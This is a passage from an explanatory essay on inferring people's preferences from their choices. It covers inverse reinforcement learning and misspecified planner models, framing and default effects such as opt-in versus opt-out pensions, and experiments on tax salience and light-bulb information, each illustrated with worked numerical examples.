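The worker now takes the ticket only when w(p) is above 0.61, which happens when p is above about 0.80. The experimenter runs the same procedure and, after seven choices, concludes that the soup is worth between 0.797 and 0.805. This result is off by 0.19, even though the experimenter controlled every probability and the worker answered consistently. More choices would narrow the range without correcting the error.

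A different kind of lottery can reveal that something is wrong. Suppose the canteen also serves bread, and the worker is indifferent between bread and a ticket with a 0.5 chance of fruit and otherwise cake. The experimenter records bread as 0.50 and soup as 0.80. If she were a perfect planner with these values, she would also be indifferent between bread and a ticket with a 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 chance of soup and otherwise cake. She actually needs a chance of about 0.88, because she values bread at w(0.5) = 0.42 and soup at 0.61, so w(p) · 0.61 must equal 0.42. Amin and Singh's algorithm doesn't include this check, because it compares every middle state with the same two extremes.

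The check shows that the worker isn't the planner the experimenter assumed, but it doesn't show what kind of planner she is. Someone who dislikes uncertainty for its own sake could make the same choices without misjudging anything. If the worker is like that, her caution belongs in the reward function. Deciding between these descriptions requires a normative assumption about whether weighting probabilities this way is a mistake.

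### Choosing which situations to try

Most experimenters can choose only among a limited set of environments, and observing people in each one takes a lot of work. Amin and Singh therefore propose an algorithm that picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that the algorithm comes close to the best possible result with only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

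They tested the algorithm in simulation on a grid of 100 squares, where one random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The algorithm could add walls but not move the agent. Even with the best of 100 single mazes, the largest error on any square was above 5, more than half the top reward. This error was 0.97 after 25 random mazes and 0.27 after 25 mazes chosen by the algorithm.

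Eliminating reward functions is wasteful if they differ only about places where nobody would go. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the environment where acting on current beliefs about the reward would lose the most reward compared with acting optimally. They call this loss regret. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected regret given those beliefs, and then choose the environment where that regret is highest. If this highest regret is zero, the average of the remaining reward functions already gives an optimal policy in every available environment.

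In one test, a simulated expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, it always went to the same goal, so the other two never appeared in the data. The algorithm moved obstacles between rounds and located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes. Placing obstacles at random worked poorly, partly because some of the mazes had no solution and so provided no information.

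Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried four harder tasks, a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots. They gave each method 50 demonstrations in total. They then trained a new agent on the inferred reward and tested it in environments where they had never observed the expert, scoring it on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Environments chosen by the algorithm | Chosen at random | One environment |
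|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

The algorithm did better than learning from a single environment on every task, but it clearly beat choosing environments at random only on the maze and the swimmer. For the other two robots, the benefit came from using several environments, however they were chosen. On the swimmer, methods that copied the expert's movements scored 110 and 130, so inferring a good reward isn't always the best way to get good performance. The experts were software agents similar to the assumed planner, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with people.

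### Separating today's rewards from tomorrow's

Two environments can be enough to recover a Boltzmann-rational planner's reward function, but Cao and colleagues show that they must differ in the right way.

Suppose that the canteen's cake contains caffeine and lowers the worker's chance of being rested tomorrow by 50 percentage points compared with fruit. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. On rested days she takes fruit 73 percent of the time, so the logarithm of her odds of taking fruit is 1. She may prefer the taste of fruit, or she may like cake just as much but want to sleep. Now the canteen switches to a recipe without caffeine that tastes the same, and she takes fruit half of the time. She is therefore indifferent between the tastes, and the whole of the earlier difference came from the value of sleep:

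1 = 0.9 · 0.5 · (V(rested) − V(tired))

Starting tomorrow rested is worth about 2.2 more to her than starting it tired. The analyst can combine this difference with her choices on tired days to recover the whole reward function up to an added constant. Because the analyst knows β, her choices also reveal the function's scale, unlike those of Amin and Singh's perfect planner.

If neither recipe affected her sleep, the method would fail. Adding 10 to the reward of everything she can do on rested days would change none of her choices, since nothing she eats makes rested days more likely. Making her more or less patient wouldn't help either. Cao and colleagues call two settings *value-distinguishing* when the equations that link them rule out reward changes like this one, which leave her choices the same. Two settings can meet this condition and still be almost useless in practice. If caffeine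 lowered her chance of being rested by 1 percentage point instead of 50, an error of 0.1 in the measured log-odds would cause an error of 11 in the value of being rested, instead of 0.2.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. A person with ten days left faces a different future from the same person with two days left, even if the canteen never changes. Building on work by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can identify a reward function that stays the same over time. The analyst must know what the person receives at the end, and the person's actions must be able to take them to every state, with enough variation in how long they spend in each.

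### Preferences and beliefs

The caffeine example assumes that the worker knows what is in the cake. If she doesn't, changing the recipe has no effect on her choices, and the analyst will conclude that she doesn't care about sleep. The analyst can't tell from her behaviour whether she doesn't know about the caffeine or doesn't care about sleep.

Economists have studied this problem as *dynamic discrete choice*, which means inferring what people want from sequences of decisions whose effects unfold over time. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim as using behaviour to recover a person's reward function, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. A common shortcut is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An analyst can then estimate beliefs by recording what follows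 each action. This shortcut produces the same mistake as above for the worker who has never heard about the caffeine.

Economists also interpret the Boltzmann formula differently. In their models, people always choose the best option, but they have passing reasons that the analyst can't see. If those reasons follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, people's choice probabilities are identical to those of a Boltzmann-rational planner. So the person from earlier who opens an app nine nights out of ten may have made a mistake on the tenth, or may have had a good reason to sleep. The formula fits both cases equally well, but the person would have been better off with the app only in the first.

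The economists recover preferences mainly to predict how people would respond to conditions that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a cut from past data. The survey describes how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. They found that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. No experiment took place, so the prediction depends on the model of how people choose and on their preferences staying the same when the taxes change.

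### How wrong can the planner be?

No analyst will ever have an exact model of a person, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask when an analyst who assumes the wrong planner still infers an acceptable reward function. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

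An analyst who assumes a perfect planner has no guarantee under either standard if the assumption is wrong in any way. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner is safer. The weaker guarantee then holds for any planner that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The stricter guarantee holds only if the analyst is wrong about nothing except β. The worker who misjudges probabilities fails even the weaker condition, because she most often chooses soup worth 0.61 over a ticket worth 0.75.

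Mistakes about the situation are harder to tolerate than mistakes about β. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for what each action leads to. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. The result is less serious than it sounds, because it requires the optimal policies to match exactly. Using a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.91 would presumably lead to a similar reward function, but the proof doesn't establish how similar.

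There is some evidence that realistic errors matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues on analysts who are wrong about which options a person had, such as an analyst who thinks the worker rejected the soup when it had sold out. In some cases, this kind of mistake has a catastrophic effect on the inferred reward.

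### Knowing how someone discounts is not enough

Even with a correct planner model, an analyst may be unable to say what would be best for the person. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount like those in Evans and colleagues' simulations, here dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. In one example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

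A second reward function adds 15 to buying the membership and subtracts 30 from both exercising and going home once the person is at the gym. The person will behave in exactly the same way, because a reward one step away counts for half and the changes cancel out. But an adviser may want to know what a more patient version of this person, with a standard discount factor of 0.9, would do. For that version, buying the membership and exercising is worth 8.9 under the first reward function, so they should do it, but −3.1 under the second, so they should go home at once.

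Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal in a single environment that is certain to end. As long as the person's actions affect which state comes next, observing the person can't determine the best policy under a standard discount factor that weights the next step differently than they do. This holds even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how they discount. A new environment could distinguish the two reward functions in the gym example. Suppose members have to wait one extra step before the gym lets them in, and the person foresees that they will go home when they get there. Buying is then worth −1 under the first reward function, so they won't buy, and 14 − 30/3 = 4 under the second, so they will.

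### Predicting behaviour somewhere new

Knowing someone's reward function isn't always enough to predict what they will do in new conditions, because they may also have beliefs that have never affected their behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines this problem for AI systems. It assumes that the observer can measure what the system is trying to maximise, and that the system always chooses the best action according to its own causal model of the world. It also assumes that the system is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

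Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. If some patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level, the observer can't tell from the old data which treatment the AI will think best for them, in line with the causal hierarchy theorem. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the observer can only conclude that the AI expects the second treatment to score between 0.4 lower and 0.8 higher than the first, so the AI could choose either.

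The bounds are tighter when the new condition was already common in the old data, or when the observer has watched the system in several environments. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. The same is true if the observer doesn't know how the measured outcome relates to the system's actual goal. The proofs don't depend on how the system works inside, so they would also apply to a person who met the same assumptions.

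## Changing how a choice is presented

If a canteen moves the soup ahead of the fruit, or puts bread on every tray unless the customer asks for something else, some customers will choose different food, even though the dishes and prices haven't changed. Economists call a feature like the order of the dishes or the default a *frame*. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, define a frame as the details that influence what people choose even though it is clear to an observer that they don't affect people's welfare.

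This definition assumes invariance, because a feature counts as a frame only if changing it leaves the person's values the same. The assumption is plausible for the order of the dishes, but not for everything that changes a choice. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season isn't a frame, because it changes what the person wants.

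Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, describe the effect of a frame with a *distortion function*, d. A person who ranks the options from best to worst by a preference ≽ behaves under frame f as if their preference were d(≽, f). The distortion function is therefore a kind of planner that takes a ranking instead of a reward function. The experimenter chooses f, observes d(≽, f) and tries to infer ≽. Benkert and Netzer assume that the experimenter already knows d, perhaps from eye-tracking or browsing records, and that every preference has at least one frame that doesn't distort it.

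### Two habits at the counter

Suppose the office worker, when rested, likes fruit best, then soup, then bread, then cake. An experimenter can find her complete ranking under each frame by watching what she takes when different dishes have sold out.

In one of Benkert and Netzer's models, a person goes through the options in order and takes the first one that is good enough. If none is, the person compares them all and takes the best. Suppose the dishes are in the order soup, bread, fruit, cake, and only soup and fruit are good enough for the worker. She takes soup when there is any, and fruit when the soup has sold out. If both have sold out, she takes bread rather than cake. An experimenter who knows that she accepts her top two dishes can infer that she prefers both soup and fruit to bread, and bread to cake, but not whether she prefers fruit to soup. She takes whichever of those two comes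 first, so the canteen can't find out which she prefers by changing the order.

The other model describes an online shopper who looks at the second page of search results only if nothing on the first page is available. The canteen equivalent is a worker who goes to the back counter only when the front counter is empty, and takes the dish she likes best at whichever counter she is at. With soup and bread at the front, her choices show that she prefers soup to bread and fruit to cake, which leaves six of the 24 possible rankings. With soup and cake at the front, they show that she also prefers soup to cake and fruit to bread. Four rankings remain, and fruit and soup are the top two dishes in all of them. The experimenter now knows to put fruit and soup at the front, but not which of the two the worker prefers. Observing her under that arrangement would reveal that, and also how she ranks bread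 and cake.

The worker who takes the first good-enough dish could still reveal her full ranking if her standards varied. Rubinstein and Salant study a person who meets three options in alphabetical order. On Mondays the person's choices follow the ranking c, a, b, and on Fridays a, c, b. If this person takes the first good-enough option, a wasn't good enough on Mondays, because the person passed it over for c. So c is better than a, and the person had lower standards on Fridays. The choices also rule out a variant in which someone who finds nothing good enough takes the last option. Such a person would choose b over a on Mondays, but this one chooses a.

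### What frames can reveal

Benkert and Netzer call a preference ≽ *identifiable* if, for every other preference ≽′, some frame f gives d(≽, f) ≠ d(≽′, f). They prove that enough data reveals the best frame for a person if and only if the person's preference is identifiable. In the two-counter model, every preference is identifiable if there are at least three dishes. In the good-enough model, no preference is, because swapping the top two dishes in a person's ranking never changes what they do.

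When a preference isn't identifiable, an experimenter might still hope to rule out some bad frames. Benkert and Netzer show that even this is impossible if the distortion function has the *frame-cancellation property*:

d(d(≽, f₁), f₂) = d(≽, f₂)

Applying frame f₂ to the behaviour seen under f₁ then gives the same result as applying it to the true preference. The good-enough model has this property. Suppose the worker takes soup over fruit when soup comes first. If she really preferred soup, she would behave as she does now under every other order. So the experimenter can't rule out that she prefers soup and that putting soup first causes no mistakes. The same argument applies to every frame, so no amount of data can show that one is worse than another. People who always accept the default in a choice between two options also have this property.

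In the two-counter model, the worker behaves as if she preferred soup to fruit when soup and bread are at the front. If that were her true preference, she would take soup when soup and fruit were both at the front, but she takes fruit.

In the two-counter model, two frames are enough to find the best arrangement for any number of dishes, unless the front counter holds exactly half of them and that half is an odd number. Then it takes three. Other models can require far more frames. Benkert and Netzer prove that m! − 1 frames are always enough for m options if preferences are identifiable. They also construct a model in which the experimenter may need all of them, because each frame can only confirm or exclude one ranking. The maximum is 23 frames for four dishes and more than 3.6 million for ten. Each frame also requires many lunches, because the experimenter has to observe a complete ranking.

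All of this assumes that the experimenter knows the distortion function. Suppose there are only two dishes, and a customer picks fruit from a printed menu and cake from a blackboard. One theory is that people choose the dish they prefer from menus and the other dish from blackboards. Another theory is the reverse. The customer prefers fruit under the first theory and cake under the second, which is the sign-flipped decomposition again. Benkert and Netzer use an example of this form to show that preferences can be identifiable under each of two theories but not when both are possible. However, if preferences are identifiable under one theory, they remain identifiable when the experimenter also allows that the person may be fully rational.

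### One pair of numbers, several answers

The choice of model matters for ordinary data too. Suppose 80 percent of customers choose soup over bread when the soup comes first, and 60 percent do when it comes second. Our estimate of the share who would choose soup if order had no effect depends on which model we use.

One approach is to assume that coming first adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of a dish's odds. For soup, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 when it comes first and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 when it comes second. If both dishes gain equally from coming first, the order-free value is halfway between, at 0.90, which corresponds to a share of about 71 percent.

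Suppose instead that customers take the first dish that is good enough. The 60 percent who take soup even when it comes second must prefer it, since they passed over the bread. Similarly, the 20 percent who take bread even when it comes second must prefer bread. The other 20 percent find both dishes good enough and take whichever comes first. The data don't show which dish they prefer, so the share who prefer soup could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, and trying more orders wouldn't narrow the range.

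Even within the log-odds approach, the 71 percent figure assumes that both dishes gain equally from coming first. If only soup gained, its order-free share would be 60 percent, and if only bread did, it would be 80 percent. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) studies a more general model in which a frame, such as a "best-seller" label, can add a different non-negative amount to each product's value. Cheung and Masatlioglu can recover the products' relative values in a version of the model similar to the Boltzmann formula, but they use data that include choices with no labels. A canteen has no equivalent of an unlabelled choice, because some dish always has to come first.

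Data can at least show that some models are wrong. In one of Cheung and Masatlioglu's examples, 70 percent of shoppers choose product a when nothing has a label, 45 percent when only b or only c has one, and 10 percent when both do. Labelling b or c alone lowers a's share by 25 percentage points. If a label only makes its own product more attractive, labelling both can lower a's share by at most 50 points, so at least 20 percent of shoppers should still choose a. Only 10 percent do, which rules out this model.

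Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that doesn't depend on a model of error. Under this criterion, a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if they never choose y when x is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach on the grounds that it avoids assumptions about hidden objectives that may be impossible to verify. But Benkert and Netzer point out that if a person chooses differently from the same options under two frames, the criterion can't identify either frame as better. It therefore gives no guidance when the choice of frame matters, unless the analyst adds a reason to disregard some of the choices.

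A model of error can even reverse the ranking that the criterion gives. In an example adapted from Rubinstein and Salant, a customer ranks four dishes on two occasions, first as fruit, soup, bread, cake and later as cake, soup, bread, fruit. Soup is above bread both times, so the customer seems to prefer soup. But suppose that whenever the customer reverses two dishes, they also reverse everything that truly lies between them. Rubinstein and Salant prove that only two true rankings then fit both reports. One is fruit, bread, soup, cake, and the other is cake, bread, soup, fruit. Bread is above soup in both. Whichever is true, one report reversed the whole ranking and the other only swapped soup and bread.

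### When each person sees only one frame

Companies and governments usually see each person choose under only one frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40 percent share their data. If sharing is the default and customers have to opt out, 65 percent do. To learn about preferences from these two figures, Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

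| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The default doesn't change what customers prefer | Customers take the default as advice |
| Frame exogeneity | Which default customers see is unrelated to how they would choose | The default changes just as a different kind of customer starts to sign up |
| Consistency principle | Customers who would choose the same thing under both defaults prefer what they choose | Some customers share their data under both because they misunderstand the risks |
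| Frame monotonicity | If the default affects customers, it pulls them all towards it | Some customers reject whatever the company has preselected |

Frame separability is an invariance assumption. Random assignment would guarantee frame exogeneity. The consistency principle is a normative assumption, because it rules out that people who choose the same option under every frame are always wrong.

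The 40 percent who share under opt-in do so against the default, so by monotonicity they would also share if sharing were the default. Likewise, the 35 percent who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. So 75 percent of customers choose consistently, and 40/75, or about 53 percent, of those prefer to share. The remaining 25 percent follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they want. Between 40 and 65 percent of all customers therefore prefer to share, depending on how many of this 25 percent do.

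Without monotonicity, these conclusions are much weaker. Suppose that 35 percent of customers always reject the default, 60 percent always accept it and 5 percent always share. The company would still see 40 percent share under opt-in and 65 percent under opt-out. But if everyone whose choice depends on the default prefers privacy, only 5 percent of customers want to share. Goldin and Reck's general bounds for this case run from 5 to 100 percent. They note that most people may prefer one option even when most choose the other under both frames.

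Whoever picks the default needs to know what the 25 percent want, because the default changes only their choices. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, argues that earlier methods for choosing defaults overlooked this by focusing on what the majority of all people want. His example is car insurance in the 1990s, when New Jersey's default was a cheaper policy with limited rights to sue and Pennsylvania's was full coverage. Some drivers care more about price and others about risk, so it was not obvious which policy would be better for those who would take whichever was the default.

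### Making people less sensitive to the default

To learn about this group, Goldin and Reck propose a second intervention, which they call a *decision quality instrument*. It changes how easily a frame sways people without changing what they prefer. An experimenter could give some people more time to decide, simplify the form for opting out, or ask some people to memorise a ten-digit number first so that they have less attention for the decision.

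Suppose that the company gives a random half of its customers a simpler form. With the old form, the results are the same as before. With the new one, 45 percent share under opt-in and 50 percent under opt-out:

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, prefer sharing | 40% | 45% |
| Consistent, prefer privacy | 35% | 50% |
| Follow the default | 25% | 5% |

The new form makes another 20 percent of customers consistent. A quarter of them, or 5 percent of all customers, prefer to share. That is less than half the rate among those who were already consistent, so it would have been a mistake to assume that the two groups want the same thing. Only 5 percent of customers still follow the default, so between 45 and 50 percent of all customers prefer to share.

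The calculation assumes that the simpler form makes nobody more sensitive to the default. It also assumes that the form doesn't change anyone's preference, which is another invariance assumption. If the form also described how advertisers use the data, customers might choose privacy because of what they had just read. Goldin and Reck suggest testing this invariance assumption in a setting with no framing effect, where a valid instrument shouldn't change anyone's choice.

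### A change of pension default

Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Employees had to opt in under the old rule, while the new rule enrolled them unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1 percent under the old rule and 85.9 percent under the new one. So 49.1 percent of employees would enrol under either rule and 14.1 percent would stay out under either, for a total of 63.2 percent who choose consistently. Of these, 77.7 percent prefer to enrol.

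The firm didn't randomise the default, so the comparison is valid only if employees hired before and after the change were alike. They were similar in the characteristics the firm recorded. Enrolment rose in every group of employees Goldin and Reck examined, as expected under monotonicity, though this doesn't prove that no individual went against the default.

The 36.8 percent who follow the default are harder to assess. Goldin and Reck report what the data imply about them under different assumptions:

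| Added assumption about those who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They are no more likely to prefer enrolment than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
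| They follow the default because too little is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The third assumption looks wrong. In groups where more employees choose consistently, more of the consistent ones also prefer to enrol. For example, employees who earned over $50,000 a year were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The last two assumptions are harder to choose between. Both imply that most employees want to enrol, but their estimates differ by 15 points for those whose savings depend on the default. A decision quality instrument, such as free financial advice for randomly chosen employees, could have provided evidence about this group, but the firm's data didn't include one.

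### Errors that every frame shares

The consistency principle fails if people make the same mistake under every frame in which an analyst observes them. Suppose an employee cares about the future but gives anything later only 70 percent of the weight she would give it today. She takes $80 now over $100 next month, because the $100 feels like $70. If her tendency to procrastinate is weaker than her tendency to overspend, she may stay out of the pension under both defaults. Goldin and Reck's method would then count her as preferring not to save. They acknowledge that it can recover only the choices people would make without the effect of the default, and those choices may still contain other errors.

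An experimenter could also look for this bias by changing the timing. If asked today to choose between $80 in 12 months and $100 in 13 months, the employee would wait for the $100, because both amounts are in the future. This shows that her choices depend on timing, but not whether the patient or the impatient choice is the mistake. Goldin and Reck show that their assumptions can hold whichever choice an analyst treats as her real preference.

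Some evidence suggests that short-sightedness doesn't explain most of the pension results. The employer matched half of employees' contributions up to a limit, but employees could keep this money only if they stayed for two years. In groups where more employees stayed that long, more of the consistent ones preferred to enrol, and this relationship accounted for over 90 percent of the differences between groups. Many of those who didn't enrol may therefore have expected to leave before then. But this evidence compares groups, not individuals, and short-sighted people may also change jobs more often.

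Following a default isn't always a mistake either. Employees may reasonably think that their employer knows more about pensions than they do, and shoppers may take a "best-seller" label as evidence of quality. In that case, the frame changes people's beliefs without changing what they ultimately want, and the planner is working well. Assigning defaults at random may then mislead people who would normally be right to trust defaults. Goldin and Reck doubt that employees took the pension default as advice, because employees whom the firm hadn't enrolled automatically didn't move towards the new rule's default contribution rate of 3 percent of salary. Experiments that provide information directly can test such explanations further.

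Some people may also have no preference for a frame to distort. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists for assuming that everyone has stable, context-independent preferences hidden beneath their errors. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, likewise argues that this assumption conflicts with the findings of behavioural economics. If the customers who follow the privacy default have no view about sharing their data, the range from 40 to 65 percent describes something that doesn't exist, and the only figure to find is the 53 percent among consistent customers. But choice data can't show whether people have no preference or have one that the default hides. The answer also affects whether nudging respects people's autonomy.

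### How long people take to choose

Researchers can learn more about people who follow the default by measuring how long they take to decide. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) start from the finding that people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. They also assume that making either option the default pulls an indifferent person toward it equally strongly, and that people who feel equally drawn to the default take equally long to accept it, whichever option it is.

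Consider a vaccine that people either have to opt into or have to opt out of. Someone who is truly indifferent will follow both defaults, and will take equally long to do so. Call this time t*. People who accept the no-vaccine default in less than t* really do prefer to stay unvaccinated, and people who accept the vaccine default in less than t* really do want the vaccine. Everyone else under the vaccine default prefers to stay unvaccinated. The share who prefer no vaccine is therefore equal to both of these quantities:

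- the share who choose no vaccine within time t* when they have to opt in
- one minus the share who choose the vaccine within time t* when they have to opt out

As the cut-off time increases, the first quantity rises and the second falls, so an analyst can find the share from the point where they meet.

Benkert and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, in which about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The share who declined was 34.2 percent under opt-in and 30.3 percent under opt-out. A third group had to choose without a default, and 33.5 percent declined. The response-time method, which used only the first two groups, predicted 33.8 percent for the third. Averaging the two groups gave 32.3 percent. Goldin and Reck's calculation gave 31.5 percent, assuming that people who follow the default want the same things as everyone else.

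This is weak evidence, because all the predictions were within about two percentage points of the result. With roughly 200 people in each group, chance alone could easily move each group's share by three points. When Benkert and colleagues redrew the two default groups at random 5,000 times, the response-time method was closest in 57 percent of the samples. The test also assumes that people choose what they prefer when there is no default. An analyst could use such a neutral frame directly where one exists, but often there isn't one. The law, for example, needs some rule for people who never state a wish about organ donation.

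Response times can also be misleading. People quickly choose a trip to Paris with an extra dollar over the same trip without it because the choice is easy, not because they care much about the dollar. The method is also unlikely to help with the worker who takes the first good-enough dish. She never compares fruit with soup, so the time she takes should depend on how quickly she can tell that a dish is acceptable, not on which of the two she likes better.

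## Removing a suspected error and seeing what changes

An experimenter can tell the office worker that the canteen's cake contains caffeine, to find out whether she buys it only because she doesn't know. Suppose she would pay up to $4 for the cake before reading a notice about the caffeine and up to $2.50 afterwards. If the notice only corrected her belief, the cake is worth $2.50 to her, and she had been overvaluing it by $1.50. If she would still pay $4, she either already knew or doesn't care, and either way a mistake about caffeine wasn't making her overvalue the cake.

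Economists apply the same method to many kinds of error. They name an error, create a condition in which it should be absent, and treat the choices people make there as the standard. Let v be the most a person would pay in the standard condition, and v̂ the most they would pay normally. The size of the error is

b = v − v̂

which is −$1.50 for the cake. The method needs the invariance assumption that the new condition removes the error without changing the person's values. It also needs the normative assumption that people choose well once the error is gone. This is more than a decision quality instrument requires, since that only has to make an error less common. In return, the experimenter gets a reason to disregard some of a person's choices, which Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't provide.

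### A tax that shoppers leave out

Most American shops post prices without sales tax and add it at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2008), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. For three weeks in 2006, they put a second tag under the price of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket. The new tag showed the price with the 7.375 percent tax included, so shoppers who were already counting the tax learned nothing new from it.

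Weekly sales of the tagged products fell by 1.30 units per category, while sales of untagged toiletries in the same store rose by 0.84. In two similar stores without the new tags, the difference between the same two groups hardly changed. Chetty and colleagues conclude that the tags reduced sales by about 2.2 units per category, or 7.6 percent. Judging by how sales responded to ordinary price changes, a price increase as large as the tax would have reduced them by 1.59 × 7.375, or 11.7 percent. The tags would have had this full effect if shoppers normally ignored the tax, and no effect if they normally counted all of it. The weight that shoppers normally gave to the tax was therefore

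θ = 1 − 7.6 / 11.7 = 0.35

Shoppers responded to a dollar of tax as they would to a 35-cent increase in the posted price. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from one store over three weeks. Chetty and colleagues repeated a version of the analysis on 4,725 other combinations of stores, weeks and products, treating each as if it had received tags, and about 7 percent showed at least as large a fall in sales.

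Hundreds of new tags may also have put people off the whole aisle, which Chetty and colleagues say they can't rule out. So they also compared two taxes on beer across American states between 1970 and 2003. One was included in the posted price, and the other was added at the till. Drinkers responded much less to the tax added at the till, with a θ of 0.06. This comparison isn't an experiment, but no unusual labels could have affected it. The two estimates of θ differ a lot, though both are far below 1.

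Most shoppers already knew about the tax. Of 91 customers surveyed at the supermarket, three-quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer correctly identified whether the tax applied for seven of eight products. Sales also recovered after the tags came down. The tags seem to have reminded people of the tax as they chose what to buy, without teaching them anything new.

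Chetty and colleagues state the two assumptions they need to draw conclusions about welfare. The first is that the tax affects shoppers only through what they buy and how much money they have left, which would be false if working out the tax were a burden. The second is that shoppers choose well when the posted price includes the tax. The sales figures fit this assumption no better than the alternative that shoppers choose well at the ordinary shelf and the tags frightened them away from deodorant they wanted. Few people would object to using the tagged shelf as the standard, though, because shoppers do pay the tax and the tag states it correctly.

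### Light bulbs and errors that cancel out

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in total sales. Suppose one shopper would pay $1 for a bulb now and $3 if well informed, while another would pay $3 now and $1 if well informed. Informing them both leaves total sales the same at every price, even though each was making a $2 mistake. To detect these mistakes, an experimenter has to measure what the same person would pay before and after being informed.

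*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) reports an online experiment of this kind with 1,533 Americans. Participants had $10 to spend and chose between one compact fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones. Most made 15 choices at different prices, read two screens of information, and then made the 15 choices again. One choice, picked at random, was carried out. The treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity, and answered a quiz question about the difference. The control group read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and trends in bulb sales.

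The quantity that matters for policy is the average error among people who were close to switching at a given price p:

B(p) = E[v − v̂ | v̂ = p]

Here v and v̂ are the extra amounts a person would pay for the fluorescent bulb over the incandescent ones. The information raised this amount by $2.30 on average. Among people who chose incandescent bulbs at equal prices but would have switched for a $1 discount, it rose by $2.11. These people had thought the fluorescent bulb was worth about 50 cents less than the alternative, so a $1 subsidy would make them about $1.61 better off each. A larger subsidy would also lead people with a stronger dislike of fluorescent bulbs to switch. Someone who thinks the bulb is worth $5 less and is wrong by $1.77 would lose $3.23 by switching.

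Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that the best subsidy is about $3. They also estimate that banning incandescent bulbs would cause an average loss of 44 cents per package sold, because many people still strongly preferred them after reading the information. If they had used only total sales, as in the supermarket experiment, their estimate of the error near equal prices would have fallen from $2.11 to $0.94, and their estimate of the best subsidy from about $3 to $1.

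Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, ran an online shopping experiment with 2,998 people and again found that shoppers respond too little to taxes left out of the posted price. They prove that a tax does more economic damage when some people overlook it more than others do, because the product then tends to go to shoppers who overlook the tax, even when others value the product more.

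### Did the information only inform?

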